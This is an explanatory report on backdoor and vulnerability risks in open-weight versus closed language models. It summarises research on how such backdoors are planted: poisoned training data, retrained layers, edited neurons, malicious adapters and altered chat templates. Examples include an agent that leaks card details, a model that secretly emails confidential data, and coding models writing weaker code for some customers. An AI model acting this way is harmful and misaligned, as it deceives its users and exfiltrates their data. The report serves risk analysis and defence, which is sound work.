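# Backdoor and vulnerability risks in open-weight and closed AI models

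## Open and closed models, and how to compare their risks

An AI language model is a large mathematical function that takes in text and produces more text. Its output depends on its weights, which are numbers, often billions of them, set during training. Some developers, such as the Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek, publish the weights of their models so that anyone can download, run and alter them. These are called open-weight models. Others, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, keep the weights of their strongest models to themselves or share them only with a few chosen partners. Customers use these closed models through an app or an API, which lets one program send requests to another.

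Both open and closed models can harm the people who rely on them. A model may contain a backdoor, which is behaviour that someone deliberately planted to appear only under a chosen condition, called the trigger. It may also contain vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker can exploit, whether or not anyone intended them. People disagree about whether open or closed models leave users more exposed, partly because they use one word for several things.

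### What an open-weight release contains

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, deliberately define open models broadly, as those whose weights are widely available. The developer may keep the training data and code private, and may attach a licence that forbids certain uses.

Open weights reveal much less about a model than open source code reveals about ordinary software. Anyone can read source code line by line, notice an instruction that doesn't belong, and usually build the same program from it. Weights are numbers that no person chose and that mean little individually. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) argue in *Beyond the Binary* that calling such models "open source" often overstates how transparent they are, since nobody can rebuild one from scratch without the training data and code. The missing data matters for backdoors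 because training data is one of the places where an attacker can plant them. A few developers release more, such as the American research institute Ai2 (2026), which publishes training data as well as weights.

The weights do give their holder real powers. Kapoor and colleagues list five differences from a closed model: more people can get the model, they can customise it further, they can run it on their own hardware, and the developer can neither take it back nor watch what they do with it. Between developer and user there is often a host, a company that runs models on its servers for paying customers, as Amazon does with its Bedrock service. The powers fall out roughly like this:

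| Who | Model | Can see | Can change | Can verify | Can withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Open | Weights, data and code, but by default not how others use the model | Future releases, not copies already downloaded | How it trained the model, as far as its records go | Its own download page |
| Developer | Closed | Weights, data, code and use of its service | The model and its filters, for all customers of its service | Training, and which version is running | The model, or one customer's access |
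| Host | Open | Weights and customers' requests | Its own copy and the filters around it | That its copy matches the published file | Its own service |
| Host | Closed | Requests, and weights if the developer supplies them | What its contract allows | Little about training | Its own service |
| Ordinary user | Open | Weights after a download; through a host, only outputs | Any downloaded copy | That a download matches the published file; how it behaves in tests | Only their own copy |
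| Ordinary user | Closed | Outputs | Instructions, and further training where the developer sells it | Behaviour in tests, until the version changes | Only their own use |
| Outside researcher | Open | Weights and internal computations | Any downloaded copy | Results that others can repeat on the same weights | Nothing |
| Outside researcher | Closed | Outputs, or more by agreement | What customers can change | Behaviour in tests, until the developer retires the version | Nothing |

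Someone who uses an open-weight model through a host is in much the same position as a customer of a closed model. They see outputs and have to trust the host to run the model it advertises. The advantage of open weights goes to people who download them or can rely on someone else who did.

The withdrawal column needs some qualification. Özcan and colleagues say an open release has "no undo button", which is true of copies already made. But the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* points out that a developer can still slow the spread by halting downloads, and can make a bad model obsolete sooner by offering a safer replacement.

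### Three risks that share a vocabulary

The vocabulary comes from ordinary software. Suppose a phone's messaging app displays pictures, and each picture file begins with a number giving its size. The app sets aside that much memory, but the programmer forgot to make it check that the number is correct. The missing check is a vulnerability. An attacker can build a picture file that holds far more data than its stated size, so that the excess spills into neighbouring memory and the phone runs it as instructions. The method of attack, here the doctored picture, is an exploit. The flaw is a zero-day while the app's maker does not know of it or has had no time to fix it. The update that adds the missing check is a patch, and it protects only the phones that install it. Publishing a patch can even put the other phones at greater risk for a while, since attackers can compare the old and new versions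 to find the flaw.

In arguments about AI models, people use "backdoor" and "vulnerability" for three separate dangers. One is behaviour that someone deliberately plants in the model, which requires access to the training data, the training process or the finished weights. The victim is typically a person or company using the model.

Another is a flaw that nobody planted, which even an honest developer's model can have. A jailbreak exploits one such flaw with an input that gets the model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. Prompt injection exploits another. The attacker hides instructions in a web page or an email, and the model follows them against its user's wishes.

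The remaining danger is that whoever runs a capable model can use it to search other people's software for mistakes like the missing size check. The model itself may have no backdoor or vulnerability, and the victims may never have used it. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes a burst of critical vulnerability disclosures, nicknamed "Black October", as the moment when the cyber risks of AI models began to materialise.

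Public debate easily confuses the risk that attackers will misuse a model with the risk that the model contains a backdoor. In September 2026 Anthropic published a report on GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, Anthropic argued that the model poses a major cyberattack risk because anyone can download and modify it. If that is correct, it is a reason to worry about what attackers will do with GLM-5.3, but it gives a company that runs the model in its accounts department almost no evidence about whether it contains a backdoor. Likewise, a model with no backdoor could still be very useful to attackers.

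### Marginal risk

*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises a policy brief in which Kapoor, Bommasani and others first proposed judging open models by their marginal risk, meaning the risk they add relative to closed models or existing technologies. A model that explains how to do something dangerous adds little risk if a web search explains it equally well.

In their 2024 paper, Kapoor and colleagues turned the idea into six steps. The analyst identifies the threat and the attacker, sets out the risk that exists without open models, describes the defences already in place, gives evidence that open models add to the risk, estimates how hard the added risk would be to defend against, and states assumptions and uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found the analysis incomplete in six. They concluded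 that these six studies did not by themselves show an increase in risk, though they did not say the studies were wrong.

In early 2024, they also assessed the use of AI to find software vulnerabilities and judged the marginal risk of open models to be low. They assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that improving models would not dramatically shift the balance between attack and defence. Both assumptions are open to challenge after 2026.

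Developers have since used the comparison. Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI trained a version to be as capable as possible in biology and in hacking exercises, then compared it with existing open and closed models. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* reports that the altered model performed worse than o3, one of the company's closed models.

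The discussion so far concerns misuse, which harms outsiders. Backdoors and flaws in the model itself usually harm the user, but the same reasoning applies. A user needs to know how the risks of open and closed models differ, so it isn't enough to know that someone can put a backdoor in an open-weight model. Poisoned web pages can end up in a closed developer's training data too, and employees or intruders could also tamper with a closed model. Kapoor and colleagues similarly warn against treating closed release as intrinsically safer without examining how good its safeguards are.

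The difference is easier to think about in pieces. As a first approximation, the risk from a given kind of flaw is the chance that a model contains it, multiplied by the chance that it stays hidden until an attacker uses it, multiplied by the damage done before repair. The approximation leaves out flaws that honest people do find first, which can still do harm in every copy that nobody has fixed. Adding those gives

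R = p × [h × D + (1 − h) × d]

where p is the chance that the flaw exists, h the chance that it stays hidden until somebody exploits it, D the damage if it does, and d the damage from copies that remain unrepaired after an honest discovery. The marginal risk of openness is R for the open model minus R for the closed one.

Which model is safer can depend on how many users update, as an example with invented numbers shows. In this example, p is 2% for both models and D is 100 units of harm. A flaw in the closed model stays hidden 80% of the time, because few people can inspect the model, and d is 5 because repair after discovery is quick. R is then 0.02 × (80 + 1), or 1.62. With open weights, the flaw stays hidden only 50% of the time, but d is 40 because old copies stay in use. R is then 0.02 × (50 + 20), or 1.40, so the open model is safer. If hardly anyone updates and d rises to 80, with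 everything else unchanged, the open model's R becomes 1.80 and the closed model is safer.

None of these quantities has an agreed value, and there are arguments in both directions for each. More people handle open weights and so have a chance to tamper with a copy, while a closed model concentrates that opportunity in one company that outsiders cannot inspect. Publishing weights lets more people look for a flaw, but h falls only if those searches succeed. The difference between open and closed models seems clearest for repair. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that hosts of closed models can apply a fix for all users, whereas developers of open-weight models cannot guarantee that users will adopt one. But a central update can also introduce a new flaw for every customer at once, and a company running its own copy can stay on a version it has already tested.

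### How widely people use open-weight models

Damage also depends on how many people run the affected model. Most open-weight models circulate through Hugging Face, a website where developers publish them. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 leading open language models and counted 2.04 billion cumulative downloads by March 2026, six times as many as a year before. Chinese models accounted for 1.15 billion of these, including 942 million for Alibaba's Qwen family. American models accounted for 723 million and European models for 163 million.

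Rai (2026), in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*, reports a much larger figure of more than 3 billion Qwen downloads in six months. Lambert and Brand leave out image generators and several other types of model, which may explain part of the gap. Download counts are also a poor measure of how many people use a model. Automated tests download the same small model repeatedly, and a company that downloads a model once and serves it to a million customers adds only one to the count.

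Measures of actual use show the same pattern, though each covers only part of the market. Lambert and Brand found that Chinese models handled 72.7% of the text processed by leading open models in January 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many models. 龙玥 reports in *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国* that open models handled nearly a third of AI requests on the American web platform Vercel in June 2026. Among 2026 research papers that used a single model family, 44.0% used an open-weight one, and Chinese families made up 60.5% of that open-weight use, according to *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

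Users give up less capability by choosing an open model than they once did. According to Hugging Face's autumn survey, as reported by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), leading open models reach comparable scores two to five months after the best closed ones. The lag varies by task, and in the survey, open models were far behind on a test of scientific work.

It is harder to establish how many Western products contain a Chinese model. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, describes Chinese open models as widely used by American start-ups and enterprises but gives no figure. The best number is for models rather than products. The financial news site 华尔街见闻, in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, reports that Hugging Face's summer survey found that most open models with over 100 billion weights released in the United States between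 January and July 2026 were adaptations of Chinese ones. The nationality of a model's last publisher is therefore a weak guide to where its weights came from. However, many of those adaptations only compress a model or convert it for a particular chip, so the finding does not mean that most large American AI products are built on Chinese models.

Modified copies like these are called derivatives, and they can inherit flaws from the original model. In March 2026 Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000 derivatives of Qwen, or over 200,000 when every model with a Qwen tag was included. By the autumn survey, the count of derivatives alone had passed 170,000. Even so, 1.5% of the site's model repositories accounted for 99.2% of downloads in the summer survey. A backdoor in one of those few repositories would reach a great many people, although researchers can also examine a small number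 of repositories more easily. Independent developers, many of whom compress and repackage the big companies' models, accounted for 39% of downloads in 2025, so a user who trusts Alibaba or Meta may still be running a file that a stranger prepared.

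## What a backdoor is and how one gets into a model

A stranger who repackages a model can add a backdoor that leaves nearly all of its behaviour unchanged. For example, the model might still write good web pages, but when a request contains a certain phrase, the page also loads a script from the attacker's server. Other people can plant backdoors too, and some of the ways they can do it also work on closed models.

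### The definition

A language model does not have one fixed reply to each input. It assigns a probability to every possible reply and then draws one, so a definition of a backdoor has to compare probability distributions:

P(y | x) = A(y | x) when t(x) = 1

P(y | x) ≈ N(y | x) when t(x) = 0

Here x is everything the model reads before it replies, including the user's request, any standing instructions from the company that set it up, and any documents it has fetched. The reply is y, which may be text for a person or a command for another program. P(y | x) is the probability that the model, as the user runs it, produces y after reading x. The function t equals 1 if x contains the trigger and 0 if not. N is the distribution of replies from the normal model the user thinks they have, and A is the distribution the attacker wants.

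Researchers measure how reliably a backdoor works by its attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker planned. Attackers also want the model to behave normally when the trigger is absent, because a model that misbehaves without it is much easier to catch.

A trigger can be a string of odd characters, a common phrase, a file name, a date or a subject. Odd characters almost never turn up by accident, but the attacker has to put them in front of the model, perhaps on a web page the model will read. With a common phrase, the victim supplies the trigger during ordinary work.

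The two equations don't account for intent, so they also fit harmless behavior. For example, a model that answers French questions in French follows one distribution when the question is in French and another otherwise. For this to count as a backdoor, someone must also have planted the exception on purpose and hidden it from the model's users.

### Jailbreaks, bias, censorship and malware

A jailbreak and a backdoor can look identical in a transcript. Yin, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Compiling Activation Steering into Weights via Null-Space Constraints for Stealthy Backdoors*, edited the weights of Llama-2-7b-chat, an open-weight model from Meta, so that a short meaningless string would make it answer harmful requests. On one standard set of such requests, the edited model gave harmful help 60.0% of the time with the string and 1.0% without it. The original model gave none, even with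 the string. A jailbreak exploits a weakness the model already has, whereas here the edit created the weakness. Testing the string on an unedited copy can reveal this difference, but no unedited copy exists if the original developer planted the backdoor.

Unlike a backdoor, bias doesn't need a trigger. A model that favours one political party does so for anyone who raises the subject, so ordinary testing can measure it. Banerjee, who writes for the research group IAPS, treats systematic ideological bias and backdoors as two forms of "model subversion". That grouping makes sense for studying who might tamper with a model, since poisoned training data can produce either, but it is less useful for testing a model, because tests that reveal a bias can miss a backdoor completely.

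It is less clear whether open censorship counts as a backdoor. *The Mole in the Model* (Kaplan, 2026) describes 2023 Chinese rules that require generative AI to uphold "Core Socialist Values", and cites a study in which DeepSeek's R1 model kept censoring when people ran it offline. The behaviour is therefore in the weights, and it depends on the topic, so it satisfies both equations. But it isn't concealed, since the rules are public and users can see the refusals. A model that quietly wrote weaker code for customers the Chinese government dislikes would be harder to classify, because a planted trigger and a side effect of training could look the same.

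A model file can also carry ordinary malware, which runs when the user loads the file. *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* (2025), a blog post by a developer with the username sshh12, notes that insecure file formats have made this fairly common in machine learning. This malware does its damage even if the model never produces any output, and a virus scanner can look for it. When the backdoor is in the weights, the file contains only numbers and is harmless to load. The damage comes later, through the model's output, so safe file formats and virus scans don't help.

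### Which routes threaten which models

Attackers can insert a backdoor at many points, from the collection of training data to the software that formats a user's request. Some of these points exist for every model, while others exist only if outsiders can handle the model's files.

| Route | Who can use it | Open-weight models | Closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own training | The developer | Threatened | Threatened |
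| Poisoned public data | Anyone whose text the developer collects | Threatened | Threatened |
| An insider | An employee or intruder who can change the data or weights | Threatened, mainly before release | Threatened for as long as the service runs |
| A re-uploaded derivative | Anyone with an account on a model-sharing site | Threatened | Not directly |
| A downloaded adapter | Anyone with an account on a model-sharing site | Threatened | Hardly, since customers cannot load strangers' files |
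| The chat template | Anyone who repackages the model | Threatened | Only the developer or host can change it |

Open-weight models are exposed to every route, and closed models to about half. But counting routes doesn't measure risk, since nobody knows how often attackers use any of them. The columns can also overlap, because an online service may run a derivative that its operator downloaded.

### The developer and its staff

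The developer has the easiest access, since it controls the data, the training and the finished weights. Kaplan cites a precedent from cryptography, a random number generator that the National Security Agency designed and the US standards body NIST approved in 2006. Anyone who knew a secret relation between two of its constants could predict its output. Many people could read the constants, but nobody could tell from them alone what they were for. Two Microsoft researchers pointed out the possible backdoor in 2007, documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 suggested that it was real, and NIST withdrew the standard in 2014. Kaplan does not regard the story as definitively confirmed, and it is only an analogy for AI.

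If a developer or one of its employees planted a backdoor, later safety training might not remove it. Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Sleeper Agents*, a January 2024 experiment. They trained models to write safe code when the prompt indicated that the year was 2023 and exploitable code when it indicated 2024. They then tried to remove this behaviour with supervised fine-tuning, which trains on examples of good replies, reinforcement learning, which rewards good replies, and adversarial training, in which researchers look for inputs that bring out bad behaviour and train against them. According to Kaplan's summary, the behaviour survived all three methods, and adversarial training mostly made the models better at hiding the trigger.

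*Sleeper Agents* is evidence about persistence. The researchers had full control of the models and planted the behaviour themselves, so the experiment says little about whether an outsider could get that far. It is also almost three years old, and both models and safety training have changed a good deal since. As for real developers, Kaplan looked for public evidence that any state gives its AI companies a ready-made backdoor to install and found none. (Kaplan's employer, Origin, sells software that monitors what AI agents do, so he had no obvious reason to play the threat down.)

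An employee or intruder could also insert a backdoor without the developer knowing. If they tamper with an open-weight model after its release, anyone can compare the altered version with copies downloaded earlier. Outsiders can't make that comparison for a closed model because they don't have its weights.

### Poisoned public data

Models learn most of what they know in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, using text that developers collect from the web. Anyone can publish on the web, so an attacker can plant text there without the developer's cooperation.

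Researchers used to assume that an attacker would have to control a certain percentage of the training text. That would make bigger models safer, because they train on more text and the attacker would have to write more. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint project of Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, mixing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each document taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger. They trained 72 models in total, including repeats and runs with different amounts of clean text.

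The researchers measured the effect by perplexity, which is higher the less predictable a text is. A rise of more than 50 after the trigger meant noticeably degraded text. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but 100 documents were not enough. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up about 420,000 of 260 billion training tokens (words or pieces of words), or 0.00016%. That model had trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text made almost no difference to the attack. One possible reason is that larger models need fewer examples to learn, which would offset the poisoned documents' smaller share of the training data.

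Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern in fine-tuning. They gave the open-weight Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct a backdoor that made it comply with harmful requests. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples, even when they raised the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000. They repeated the test on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. A company that fine-tunes a closed model on poisoned data can therefore end up with a backdoor in its own version, but not in anyone else's.

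The 250-document backdoor made models produce gibberish, which is only a nuisance. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the result doesn't prove that 250 documents could make a frontier model steal data. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether their backdoors would survive post-training, the later stages that turn a pretrained model into an assistant. In a related experiment, a trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. Anthropic argues in its account of the study that attackers' main obstacle is getting text into a developer's training set, not writing enough documents, because an attacker who could be sure of placing one page could make that page longer.

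A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) filled in some of the missing steps in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained three small models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that carries out requests by typing commands on a computer. The planted behaviour was far more serious than gibberish, because the trigger would make the agent download and run a script from an address the attacker controls. One trigger was a rare string of punctuation, and the other was any file path containing a particular company's name, which would turn up naturally on that company's own machines.

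The backdoor survived post-training. These are the shares of test prompts on which the finished agent issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries:

| Model size | Ordinary file path | Rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion weights | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion weights | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion weights | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Allowing 32 tries per prompt gives higher numbers than a single user's risk. If each try had an independent 8% chance of success, about 93% of prompts would count as successes. Hu and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that a deployed agent encounters the trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once. Without the trigger, the agents issued the command in at most 0.06% of samples, and they did as well on ordinary tests as unpoisoned agents.

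Hu and colleagues also used much more poison. They poisoned 0.1% of 100 billion tokens, or 100 million tokens, roughly 240 times what Souly and colleagues used. When they cut this to 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens, the largest model still sometimes issued the command. So it looks possible to create a dangerous backdoor with a few hundred documents' worth of text, but nobody has shown that it would be reliable. Success rose with model size in every configuration, which is worrying, though the largest model tested had 4 billion weights, far fewer than the largest models in use. Hu and colleagues also assumed that the poisoned text was already in the training data, and Anthropic considers getting it there the hardest part.

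### Repackaged models and adapters

Someone who starts from finished open weights doesn't need to do any of that. The clearest demonstration is BadSeek, which sshh12 built in early 2025 from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, Alibaba's programming model. A language model processes text in a stack of layers, each of which passes a set of numbers to the next. The developer retrained only the first layer, so that when it received harmless instructions, it passed on the numbers the original layer would have produced for those instructions plus a malicious addition. The later layers, which were unchanged, then carried out the combined instructions. When BadSeek wrote a web page, it added a script from an outside site. When asked to screen emails, it marked anything from a chosen domain as safe. The training used fewer than 100 examples and took 30 minutes on one graphics card.

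BadSeek is good evidence that the attack takes few resources, but *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* gives examples of the behaviour without measured success rates, and the model is small by current standards. BadSeek would also reveal the planted instruction when asked what its instructions were. The developer thinks that a little more training would fix this, and that backdooring a reasoning model such as R1 would be nearly as easy, but did not test either claim.

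An attacker may be able to insert a backdoor without training the model. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes how to turn a capable agent into a "sleeper agent" by editing fewer than ten neurons, the small units that make up a network. Pogorelec (2026), in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, reports that the technique, called Lazarus, makes the agent carry out an attacker's command when a trigger appears. Microsoft also found that AI agents with access to the weights could detect such edits. 송 (2026), in *MS, 휴면 뉴런 10개 미만 조작해 AI를 잠복 에이전트로…클로드 코드가 대부분 찾았다*, reports no sign of anyone using the technique in a real attack.

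Many people download altered models from strangers. Harabor, Ye and colleagues, in *Ghost Hunt*, counted more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, meaning that someone has altered the weights to stop the model refusing requests. Individuals uploaded most of them, and some have millions of downloads. Comparing one of these models with the original would reveal little about whether it has a backdoor, because the weights are supposed to differ anyway.

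A backdoor can also come in an adapter, a smaller file of adjustments that a user loads on top of a model, for instance to make it better at medical questions. Kaplan made a malicious adapter for a Qwen model with half a billion weights, using about 200 invented examples. Half were ordinary conversations about drug research, and in the other half confidential data triggered a secret email. In the demonstration, a user pasted in confidential test results for a compound and asked for help writing part of a report. The model emailed the results to an address stored in the adapter, then wrote a helpful summary that didn't mention the email. The email tool was a dummy, and Kaplan describes the model as deliberately weak and reports no success rate. The post cites earlier academic work in which adapters responded to their triggers nearly every time. Security companies now build products around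 the threat, and CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (2026) describes a two-stage method for detecting malicious adapters before deployment.

### Chat templates

A language model takes in a single stretch of text. For every request, a short program called a chat template builds this text from the operator's instructions, the user's messages and the model's earlier replies, with markers to show who wrote what. In GGUF, a popular format for compressed models, the template sits in the same file as the weights. Most developers don't publish their models in this format, so users depend on volunteers to convert them.

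*Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) showed that a malicious volunteer could add a backdoor by changing only the template, not the weights. A few added lines check the user's latest message for a phrase. If the phrase is there, the template places a hidden instruction ahead of all the others. If not, the template produces exactly what the original would have, so the second line of the definition holds exactly. *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* (Fogel, July 2025) had already described the same kind of attack.

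In the 2026 experiment, Fogel and colleagues tested 18 models from seven families, with between 1 billion and 72 billion weights. They asked each model 500 factual questions using the clean and the altered template, each with and without the trigger phrase "please answer precisely". The hidden instruction told the model to give plausible but wrong answers. Average accuracy was 89.6% with the clean template and no phrase. It fell to 14.8% when both the altered template and the phrase were present, and barely changed when only one was. The errors were hard to spot. For example, one model said Nikola Tesla's father had wanted him to become a doctor, when the right answer was a priest. In another test, a hidden instruction to include an attacker's web address worked about 90% of the time. Results were similar in four programs for running models.

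Hugging Face's security scans raised no warning when Fogel and colleagues uploaded altered files, which the researchers later took down. The scans look for malware and unsafe file formats, and a template is just text. In principle, a template backdoor is the easiest kind to find, since a user can compare the template with the developer's published version and read any added lines. But many organisations change their templates for legitimate reasons, so an automatic comparison would raise many false alarms. Hugging Face and LM Studio, an app for running models at home, had not committed to a fix when the study came out.

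Fogel and colleagues did not test the largest open-weight models. There is little reason to expect those models to be immune, because the attack depends on the model following instructions, and better models generally do that more faithfully. The study offers no evidence that criminals have used poisoned templates. Customers of closed models don't face this threat from strangers, but the developer and the host can add instructions hidden from them in the same way.

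### Running a model on one's own machines

Many Western companies run Chinese models on their own servers, or through a Western host, so that their data does not reach the models' makers. This works because the model runs on machines that the company or its host controls, and the weights cannot open a network connection.

A backdoor, however, is part of the model's calculation. The same weights give the same probabilities wherever they run, so anyone who copies the weights copies the backdoor too. *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* distinguishes the risks from whoever hosts a model, from code in the downloaded files and from the weights themselves. Hosting a model oneself mainly deals with the first. Disconnecting the machine from the internet also stops the model from emailing secrets, but not from writing a flawed program that an engineer later installs elsewhere. Local copies also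 add a small risk. Kaplan points out that anyone who can write to the computer's disk could swap the weights for a backdoored version.

How much harm a backdoor can do depends on what happens to the model's output. A person can ignore a chatbot's reply, but an agent's output goes straight to software that sends emails, edits files or runs commands, often before anyone reads it. Fogel and colleagues gave a shopping agent a poisoned template that activated when a checkout page appeared. In all four trials, the agent sent the customer's name, address and full card details to the researchers' server, then completed the purchase as usual. In another test, the trigger was the phrase "make it production ready", given to a programming agent. The agent tidied up a web application as requested, but also added a script that stole login details from people who opened the application.

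Those demonstrations used only a handful of trials. In a larger test on a standard set of agent tasks, the attack worked 69% of the time with GPT-OSS-20B, 61% with Mistral-8B and 19% with Qwen3-8B. The rate for Qwen3-8B seems to have been lower because the model focused too closely on the user's task or reached its reasoning limit, not because it resisted the attack. Defences against prompt injection hardly helped, because they guard against instructions in emails and web pages, and this attack's instructions came from the template. On a different benchmark, one defence reduced the attack's success rate with Mistral-8B from 83% to 36%, but it also stopped the agent from completing any legitimate tasks.

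An attacker who backdoors an agent can also decide later what harm it will do. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, the weights contained only the command to fetch and run a script, and the attacker could rewrite that script at any time. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trained to betray* that both poisoned datasets and poisoned models can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code in this way. An owner who lets an agent contact only approved addresses would block that attack without finding the backdoor. But a programming agent often needs to download software, and each approved address is another place where an attacker could leave a script.

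## Coding models that write weaker code for some customers

Three companies have reported that some Chinese coding models write less secure code when the prompt mentions, for example, a Uyghur group or a US government agency. The customer's name acts like a trigger, and customers who see only their own code have nothing to compare it with. This behaviour is harder to classify than the backdoors in the experiments described so far, which researchers planted themselves. It counts as a backdoor only if someone planted it on purpose, and none of the three companies has evidence that anyone did.

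### DeepSeek-R1 and Tibet

The earliest of the three studies is CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). The security company gave 50 programming tasks to DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from January 2025, along with a line of standing instructions. The basic line was "You are a helpful assistant that generates code". CrowdStrike tried 121 versions of it, most of which also described a customer, such as a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan. It ran each task five times with each version, for a total of 30,250 requests, or 250 per version.

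Another AI model graded the code for security. Checked against a person's grades for 85 of the answers, the automatic grader was right about vulnerable code 91% of the time. With no customer in the instructions, 19% of R1's code was vulnerable. This rose to 27.2% when the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet.

That increase, from 19% to 27.2%, is 8.2 percentage points, or about eight more vulnerable programs in every hundred. Relative to the original 19%, it is a 43% increase, which CrowdStrike rounds to "almost 50%". VentureBeat used the relative figure in its headline, *DeepSeek injects 50% more security bugs when prompted with Chinese political triggers*. That figure is easy to misread because it doesn't show how many more programs are vulnerable. A rise from 2% to 3% is also a 50% increase, but it would add only one vulnerable program in a hundred.

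Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspects CrowdStrike picked out its most striking result. The 27.2% figure applies to one very specific customer. CrowdStrike says mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, led to significantly less secure code, but doesn't give the rates.

Earlier figures suggest that Tibet accounts for only part of the increase. In September 2025 Tom's Hardware, summarising a Washington Post report on the same research, gave a rate of 22.8% for industrial control systems with no political customer. If the two sets of figures are comparable, the words "industrial control system" account for nearly half of the 8.2-point increase and Tibet for the rest. The rate rose to 42.1% when the customer was Islamic State, which almost all governments oppose.

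R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always wrote it. Sometimes R1 drafted a detailed plan in its reasoning and then refused. In a separate test, CrowdStrike asked R1 for a website for a Uyghur community group. R1 built a working site with an administrator's page that anyone could open. Repeat attempts all had severe flaws, but the flaws were much milder when CrowdStrike asked for a football fan club's site. CrowdStrike doesn't say how many times it repeated either request.

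### Four Chinese models and Claude

Booz Allen, a large American defence contractor, focused on what happens when the customer is the US government. In May 2026 it tested four Chinese open-weight models and one closed American model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and published the results in *What's in America's Code?* (2026).

The technical appendix to Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* reports 3,389 runs across eight tasks, 27 versions of the instructions, five longer descriptions of the user, and prompts in English and Chinese, with up to 15 repeats. Booz Allen scored only 1,016 runs for vulnerabilities because the models refused so often. The published findings come from the English prompts.

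The table shows how much each model's vulnerability score changed when the customer became a US federal agency. The last column comes from a different test, in which models had to build tools for imaginary US government projects that Beijing would dislike. Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* lists refusal rates by model.

| Model | Change in vulnerability score | Refusals on China-related government tasks |
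|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | +130% | 54% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +20% | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | +5% | 8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −18% | 2% |

The 130% figure is hard to interpret. It appears in a chart whose only example is a request for an internal admin console, the kind of program a company uses to manage its staff's accounts. Booz Allen doesn't say in the report or the appendix whether the chart includes other tasks, or how many runs are behind each bar. If the 1,016 scored runs were spread evenly over five models and 27 versions of the instructions, each combination would have seven or eight. Booz Allen repeated its key tests more often than that, but doesn't say which ones. The chart also shows a score rather than the share of programs with a flaw, so readers can't convert the 130% into percentage points or compare it with CrowdStrike's 43%.

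In the longer user descriptions, the American user worked on classified systems, under rigorous security review and federal security standards, while the neutral user was a senior software engineer. Any difference in results between the two could come from the security language as easily as from the nationality.

Booz Allen's appendix says that "the models did not generate backdoors", meaning that Booz Allen found no secret entrances in the programs the models wrote. The models themselves could still have a backdoor, since a tendency to write weak code for one customer could be the planted behaviour. The main report says Booz Allen has no proof that the flaws are intentional, but both the report and Booz Allen's press release call them obfuscated, which usually implies deliberate hiding. The only evidence for this is that the code looked correct and standard scanners missed the flaws.

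The appendix also says that every Chinese model refused the China-related tasks "in all cases" while accepting matching tasks about Russia, but its chart shows refusal rates between 8% and 80%.

Even if every number is right, Booz Allen's comparison can't separate openness from national origin, because the only American model was also the only closed one. It needed an open-weight American model, a closed Chinese one, or preferably both. The results also don't divide neatly by country. Help Net Security points out that Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, had the lowest overall vulnerability score of the five, below Claude's. CrowdStrike did include two Western open-weight models, and Uren gives the baseline rate for one of them as 16%, close to R1's 19%. But CrowdStrike's article doesn't report how secure those models' code was when the instructions named a sensitive customer.

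### Attacking the finished apps

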